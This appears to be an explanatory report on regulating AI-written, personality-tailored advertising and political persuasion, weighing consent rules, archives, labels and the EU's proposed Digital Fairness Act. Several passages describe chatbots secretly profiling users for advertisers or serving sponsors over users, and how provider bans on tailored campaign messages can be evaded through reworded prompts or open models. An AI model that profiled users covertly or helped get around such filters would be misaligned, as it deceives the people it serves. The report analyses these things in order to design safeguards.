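The most promising rules would limit what companies can do with personal data and make political messages public. In experiments, warning people that an ad is tailored to their personality has done little to make it less persuasive. A ban on writing such ads would be very hard to enforce, and campaigns could switch to generic AI messages, which persuade about as well. The European Union is considering a new consumer law, but the current draft would still let companies target most adults by personality.

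The table compares the main options, starting with rules on inferring traits and ending with measures that help the recipient.

| Rule | Does it reach the harm? | Can regulators enforce it? | Cost to legitimate speech | Who can evade it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in before inferring traits | Privacy: yes. Persuasion: slightly | Against large companies | Low | Small campaigns, and software that never names a trait |
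| Opt-in before using chat histories for ads | Privacy: yes | Yes, as there are few big providers | Low | Chatbots that draw people out in a single conversation |
| Ban on text written for a trait | Only the small matching effect | Barely | High | Anyone with an open model or a reworded prompt |
| Ban on microtargeted political ads | Yes, on platforms | Yes, on platforms | Moderate | Campaigns that use texts, email or chatbots |
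| Minimum audience size | Hardly | Yes, on platforms | Low | Anyone who targets a few large groups |
| Public archive of every version | Contradictory promises: yes | Yes for ads, less so for chats | Low | Groups that hide who they are |
| Labels and warnings | Depends on what they reveal | Yes, if regulators can check the data source | Low | Advertisers that lie about their data |
| Training people to spot tailoring | Unknown | No enforcement needed | None | Advertisers that use a different trait |

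### Consent before inference

Lawmakers could ban companies and campaigns from inferring personality in order to persuade people, or allow it only when people opt in. Such rules can be worthwhile even if matching messages to personality barely works, because a company that infers a woman's anxiety from her posts has intruded on her privacy whether or not its ad changes her mind.

An opt-in protects people only if the question is clear and honest. When Kogan's app asked people for their Facebook data, almost half refused until it falsely promised not to take their names. In *Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommends making refusal easier through a law that recognises automatic signals from browsers and phones that refuse tracking, and that stops companies from charging extra for privacy.

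Regulators could enforce such a rule against large companies, which keep records. The ICO found Cambridge Analytica's models in the company's own files, though only after a scandal. Regulators have little chance of catching a small campaign that pastes voters' public posts into a model on a laptop. The rule would restrict little legitimate speech if it exempted research and people who ask a chatbot to assess their own personality.

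Companies could also get around a rule about personality by never calculating a trait score. Software can learn from past clicks that people who like certain pages respond to reassuring ads, without labeling those people as anxious. To cover this, the rule would have to apply to any use of personal data to predict what will persuade someone, which would include much of online advertising.

### What chatbots remember

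A separate rule for chat histories would make sense because people confide in chatbots and a few companies hold most of the data. The rule could let a provider use a person's chat history to help them, but require separate consent to use it for choosing or wording ads. A user who asked about hotels in Rome could still see a hotel ad, since choosing that ad requires only her current question.

Auditors could check whether a provider's advertising system can access saved notes and old conversations. Turning off personalised ads should also stop the provider from building the profile. The EDPB already holds, likewise, that a social media platform should not go on collecting data to profile a user while she has chosen a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

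But a single conversation can reveal a lot about someone's personality, as Peters and colleagues showed in an experiment with a chatbot that secretly probed for it. The rule should therefore also ban chatbots from secretly assessing users' personality for an advertiser or a campaign. Investigators could enforce this by reading the chatbot's hidden instructions, at least where a company has written the aim down.

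### Refusing to write the message

Providers could refuse to write persuasive text tailored to a particular personality, or the law could forbid it. OpenAI already bans individualised campaign messages, but Simchon and colleagues did not break its rules when they reworded ads to suit a personality trait in 2023. They repeated their automatic check of the text with Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, and reached similar conclusions. A campaign can run such a model on its own computers without a provider's permission.

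Even on a provider's own service, a request for a personality-tailored ad can look harmless. If the provider blocked adjectives such as "reserved and quiet", which were used in the prompt for the introvert iPhone ad, a campaign could instead ask for an ad for someone who would rather read than go to a party.

A filter strict enough to catch requests for personality-tailored persuasion would also block a nurse who wants help persuading a frightened patient to have a scan, or a charity worker writing to a shy donor. Most people would want both to get that help. A legal ban would need exceptions for many such cases, and in the United States it would also face a First Amendment challenge.

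Ordinary help raises the same difficulty. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that crowds exhaust her and asks which phone to buy. An honest answer might praise the same quiet design as the introvert ad, in almost the same words. The important questions are whether the chatbot is working for her or for a phone company, and whether she knows. A rule could require chatbots to disclose sponsors and forbid them to use what a person confides on a sponsor's behalf. This would address both questions without requiring anyone to judge the wording.

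Refusals are still useful against careless or casual users. A provider can also look for accounts that request thousands of versions of one political message, a pattern that is easier to recognise than a single tailored ad. But well-funded campaigns can avoid both measures, and they are also the ones that can reach millions of people.

### Limits on political targeting

Some American proposals would restrict who receives a political ad but not what it says. Representative Anna Eshoo's Banning Microtargeted Political Ads Act, introduced in 2020 but not passed, would have stopped online platforms from targeting political ads by personal data. It made exceptions for broad areas, such as a congressional district, and for people who opted in. Ellen Weintraub, then a member of the Federal Election Commission, suggested in 2019 that platforms let campaigns target ads no more narrowly than one political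 level below the election. An ad about a governor's race could then go to a whole state or to chosen counties.

Such a ban would end most personality targeting through platform ads, and regulators could enforce it because a few companies deliver most of those ads. But it would not cover texts, emails or a campaign's own chatbot, where a language model can most easily write a different message for each person. It could also make advertising more expensive for small campaigns, which would have to pay to reach people with no interest in their issue. After the EU introduced its consent rules, Google and Meta stopped selling political ads there, so a strict rule can remove more speech than lawmakers intended.

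A minimum audience size would hardly affect personality targeting. Suppose a campaign has data on one million voters and each ad must go to at least 10,000 people. Dividing voters into high and low on one trait gives two audiences of 500,000. Dividing them on all five traits gives 32 audiences of about 31,000 on average. The minimum would become a serious obstacle only if the campaign used three levels of every trait, which gives 243 audiences of about 4,100. In the experiments by Tappin and colleagues, targeting on one attribute was enough to get the full measured benefit. In a chatbot conversation, the audience is always one person, so a minimum would have to exempt chatbots or ban them.

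### A public archive of every version

A public archive of political ads deals with a different harm, candidates making contradictory promises to different groups. It would let rivals, journalists and voters see what a candidate tells other people. The Honest Ads Act, which US senators first introduced in 2017, would have made large platforms keep public copies of political ads and describe the audience for each, but Congress has not passed it.

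An archive would expose tailoring only if it included every version of an ad, the audience for each one and the kinds of personal data that determined who saw it. A large campaign can run tens of thousands of versions a day, too many to read, but software can now do much of the sorting. Researchers could have a model summarise each ad's main argument, as Argyle and colleagues did, and then look for conflicting promises.

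Conversations are harder to archive because they contain voters' own words. A campaign could instead publish its chatbot's instructions, the approved material and a list of the personal data the chatbot receives, and keep the conversations for a regulator to inspect if someone complains. This would restrict little legitimate speech, although small groups would have more paperwork. The main weakness is that groups hiding their identity won't submit anything.

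### The EU's planned consumer law

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices and add new rules for digital services. It covers companies that deal with consumers, so it would not apply to a political party's messages.

According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 12 of the proposed act would ban companies from using profiling to target ads at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and from using special categories of data, such as health or religion, to target ads at anyone. Online platforms already have to follow similar rules, which the proposal would extend to other companies. A retailer could still send party-themed phone ads to adults with high extraversion scores.

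An anxiety score might fall under the ban if it reveals something about a person's health. According to CIPL (2026), a data policy think tank, the EU's highest court now treats data as sensitive if it lets someone infer a sensitive characteristic "with a sufficient degree of likelihood". A company might therefore argue that its scores are too inaccurate to count as sensitive data. The guidance in the EU's political advertising rules rules out this defence by covering wrong guesses too, and the new law could do the same.

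In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't include one. Article 13 would protect vulnerable adults from harmful personalised prices, though the proposal has no matching rule for personalised ads. A shop that knew a customer had just been bereaved could be barred from using that to raise her prices, yet could still use it to choose her ads, as long as the ads didn't break the general rules on aggressive or manipulative selling.

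Restoring the broader ban would probably do more to prevent serious harm than a general rule about personality targeting. For example, it would cover gambling ads aimed at people who show signs of addiction, among whom even a small rise in response could do great damage. It would need exceptions for helplines and debt advice, and regulators would have to define vulnerability carefully, since most people are vulnerable at some point.

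In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a German critique of the proposal, Meineck (2026) goes much further and calls for a ban on all tracking and profiling for advertising. He points out that under the proposal, companies could still sort people by whether they are poor or think of themselves as losers. Under his ban, advertisers would have to choose ads by context, such as sports equipment in a fitness app, and couldn't avoid the rule by not naming a trait. Sellers would probably lose little by giving up personality scores, because the gains from matching ads to personality are small. Losing age, interests and past purchases as well could cost them much more, but the experiments on personality don't show how much.

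Other critics are more positive about the proposal. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes several of its measures but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. She quotes the Commission's estimate that the package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. However, most of the package's measures have nothing to do with personality. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances but question the proposal's scope and coherence.

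The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases it handles itself. The European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions on the proposal when it came out. The rules would apply only 12 months after a final law entered into force.

### Telling people that an ad is tailored

Disclosure is popular with lawmakers because it restricts no speech. Matz and colleagues tested it in a repeat of their iPhone experiment with 471 people. They told one group nothing about the ads' origin, a second group that GPT-3 had written the ads, and a third that GPT-3 had also tailored them to different personalities, such as "people who are outgoing and social". Neither disclosure detectably weakened the matching effect.

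This is fairly weak evidence that disclosure fails. With about 157 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about ±0.26 for extraversion, nearly as large as the matching effect of 0.29. A disclosure that halved the effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants were also comparing two AI-written ads, so a disclosure that made them distrust both equally would not have changed their preference.

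*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes larger tests with people from the top and bottom 30% for openness. Each person saw five political ads that clashed with their personality and ten that matched it. Five of the matching ads came with a popup, which in the later two studies read that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". The table gives the average persuasiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

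| Study | People | Mismatched ads | Matched ads with a warning | Matched ads without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

On average, the warning removed about a quarter of the matched ads' advantage. The reduction was statistically significant only in the third study, and the researchers concluded that the warning had no practical effect in any of the studies. But they treated any change of less than 0.126 points as practically zero, and the whole advantage was only 0.15 to 0.21 points, so a warning could remove more than half of it and still count as having no practical effect. A safer conclusion is that most of the advantage probably survives a warning.

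### Revealing where the data came from

A label can also show how the advertiser got its information, which seems to matter more to people. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (published online in 2018), Kim, Barasz and John asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways of targeting ads on Facebook. They found ads based on what they had stated about themselves more acceptable than ads based on what the company had inferred (4.08 against 3.11 on a 7-point scale). They also preferred companies to use their activity on the same website rather than on other sites.

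The researchers then showed 348 people an ad for an online art gallery. Average interest in the gallery was 2.96 out of 7 with no note beside the ad, 3.10 when a note said the ad was based on information that people had stated themselves, and 2.52 when the note said it was based on information "that we inferred about you". Everyone saw an ad for the same gallery, so the notes probably caused the difference. In a similar experiment with 449 people and a bookstore ad, revealing that the ad drew on clicks from another website reduced interest from 3.87 to 2.83.

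Interest in the art gallery fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Matching an ad to personality scores inferred from Facebook data gains only about 0.075, so an honest label could take away around four times as much as the matching adds. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different products and measures, and the true effect of the label could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.55. Still, the comparison suggests that a prominent label could make inferring personality not worth doing for advertisers.

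It may also explain why the popups did so little. Participants in those studies knew that their openness scores came from questionnaires they had filled in on the same survey site, a kind of source that Kim and colleagues found people accept. The popup researchers suggest this explanation themselves. Matz and colleagues' disclosures didn't mention participants' data.

Labels can help some advertisers. Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 9,079 users of a loyalty rewards site, in which changing the heading "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" slightly increased clicks and spending on the recommended products. A rule that made every company disclose its data sources would therefore favour those whose sources people find acceptable. The rule would have to require the label to appear beside the ad, as in these experiments. Facebook put its explanations behind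 a "Why am I seeing this ad?" button, which few people are likely to press.

### Teaching people to recognise tailoring

People can also learn to spot tailored ads. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) showed British women ten ads from the 2017 Facebook beauty campaign, five for extraverts and five for introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Some of the women first answered eight questions about extraversion and learned how they ranked among other people. This group was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for women who had answered questions about technology instead.

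In a second experiment, answering the extraversion questions without seeing a score raised accuracy to 83%. Reading a description of extraversion had no detectable benefit (72%, compared with 70% for a description of an unrelated trait). People apparently need to think about their own personality, so they may not learn much from a general leaflet about psychographic targeting.

The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because participants knew that every ad was aimed at a personality type. A participant who had learned that she was an extravert only had to pick the ads with parties in them. In real life, nobody tells her whether an advertiser is targeting a trait, or which one. An advertiser that inferred her personality from Facebook data would also have about a 40% chance of sending her the ad for the opposite type. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether recognising that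 an ad was targeted made it less persuasive, and the popup experiments suggest that it might not.

### Detecting tailored text automatically

Software could do the spotting instead, perhaps as a browser extension. Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, built a tool for this from data on Reddit's fiction-writing forums. They trained one model on the comments of 1,105 users who had taken a personality questionnaire and used it to estimate the personalities of 10,050 others. They then trained a second model to predict those estimates from the stories people had read and liked.

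The second model's predictions correlated at only 0.13 with the estimated traits. When the researchers checked the predictions against the questionnaire scores of 939 people, the average correlation was 0.05. If scores are normally distributed, a model with that correlation would put a reader on the correct side of the median about 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

The software does better with text that a model has tailored. Going by the figures in the later paper on political ads, it would rate ChatGPT's version for open people as the more open of the two in roughly 70% of pairs. But a browser extension would have only one version to rate, and many ordinary ads happen to suit the reader. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 ads a reader sees are tailored to her, and the extension flags 70% of those and 30% of the rest. It would flag 35 tailored ads and 285 ordinary ones,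 so about nine in ten warnings would be wrong. The extension would also need to know her personality, so she would have to let it profile her.

A public archive avoids most of these problems because researchers can compare all the versions without needing to know anything about individual readers.

### Why single out tailoring?

The strongest objection to special rules for tailoring is that it adds so little to a message's effect. By the earlier estimate, even a perfectly enforced ban on matching would remove only about 3% of a matched ad's effect, and a campaign could easily comply by sending generic AI messages instead. Regulators might achieve more with rules that apply to all persuasive AI, such as bans on fraud and a duty to say who is paying. A ban on tailoring could also mislead voters into thinking that regulators had dealt with AI persuasion.

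This is a good argument against treating tailoring as the main source of AI's persuasive power, but it doesn't answer objections to tailoring that are unrelated to its average effect.

The simplest objection is about privacy. Reading someone's diary to find out how to sell her a phone is wrong even if she doesn't buy one, and inferring her fears from private chats is similar. Many people seem to agree. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States in which people across the political spectrum disapproved of targeting based on sensitive information. But people also tend to find personalised services more acceptable than the data collection behind them, so surveys alone aren't enough to decide which uses to forbid.

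The autonomy objection is that tailored messages can influence people in ways they can't see and therefore can't resist. A voter may think that a party tells her a story about burglaries because it cares about crime, when it chose the story because she is anxious. If she knew that, she could allow for it when judging the story. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues argue that tailoring comes close to manipulation when it targets weaknesses such as specific anxieties.

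Critics of the manipulation objection can reply that good teachers, doctors and canvassers also adapt to their listeners, and people don't usually call that manipulation. The objection is therefore much stronger against hidden appeals to someone's anxiety than against a phone ad that shows a party. It also depends partly on tailoring having some effect, because a message that changes nothing can hardly take away people's control over their decisions, even if the attempt was wrong.

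Public scrutiny is a separate reason to limit targeting, even if targeted promises don't win votes, because rivals and journalists can't challenge promises they never see.

None of these arguments requires a ban on tailoring messages to personality types. Privacy justifies limits on the data used for all targeting, including by age or location. Public scrutiny justifies archiving generic political ads along with tailored ones. Autonomy justifies telling people how an advertiser chose the message they see, and forbidding advertisers to exploit serious vulnerabilities, whether they learned of them from a personality score, a purchase or a conversation with a chatbot.
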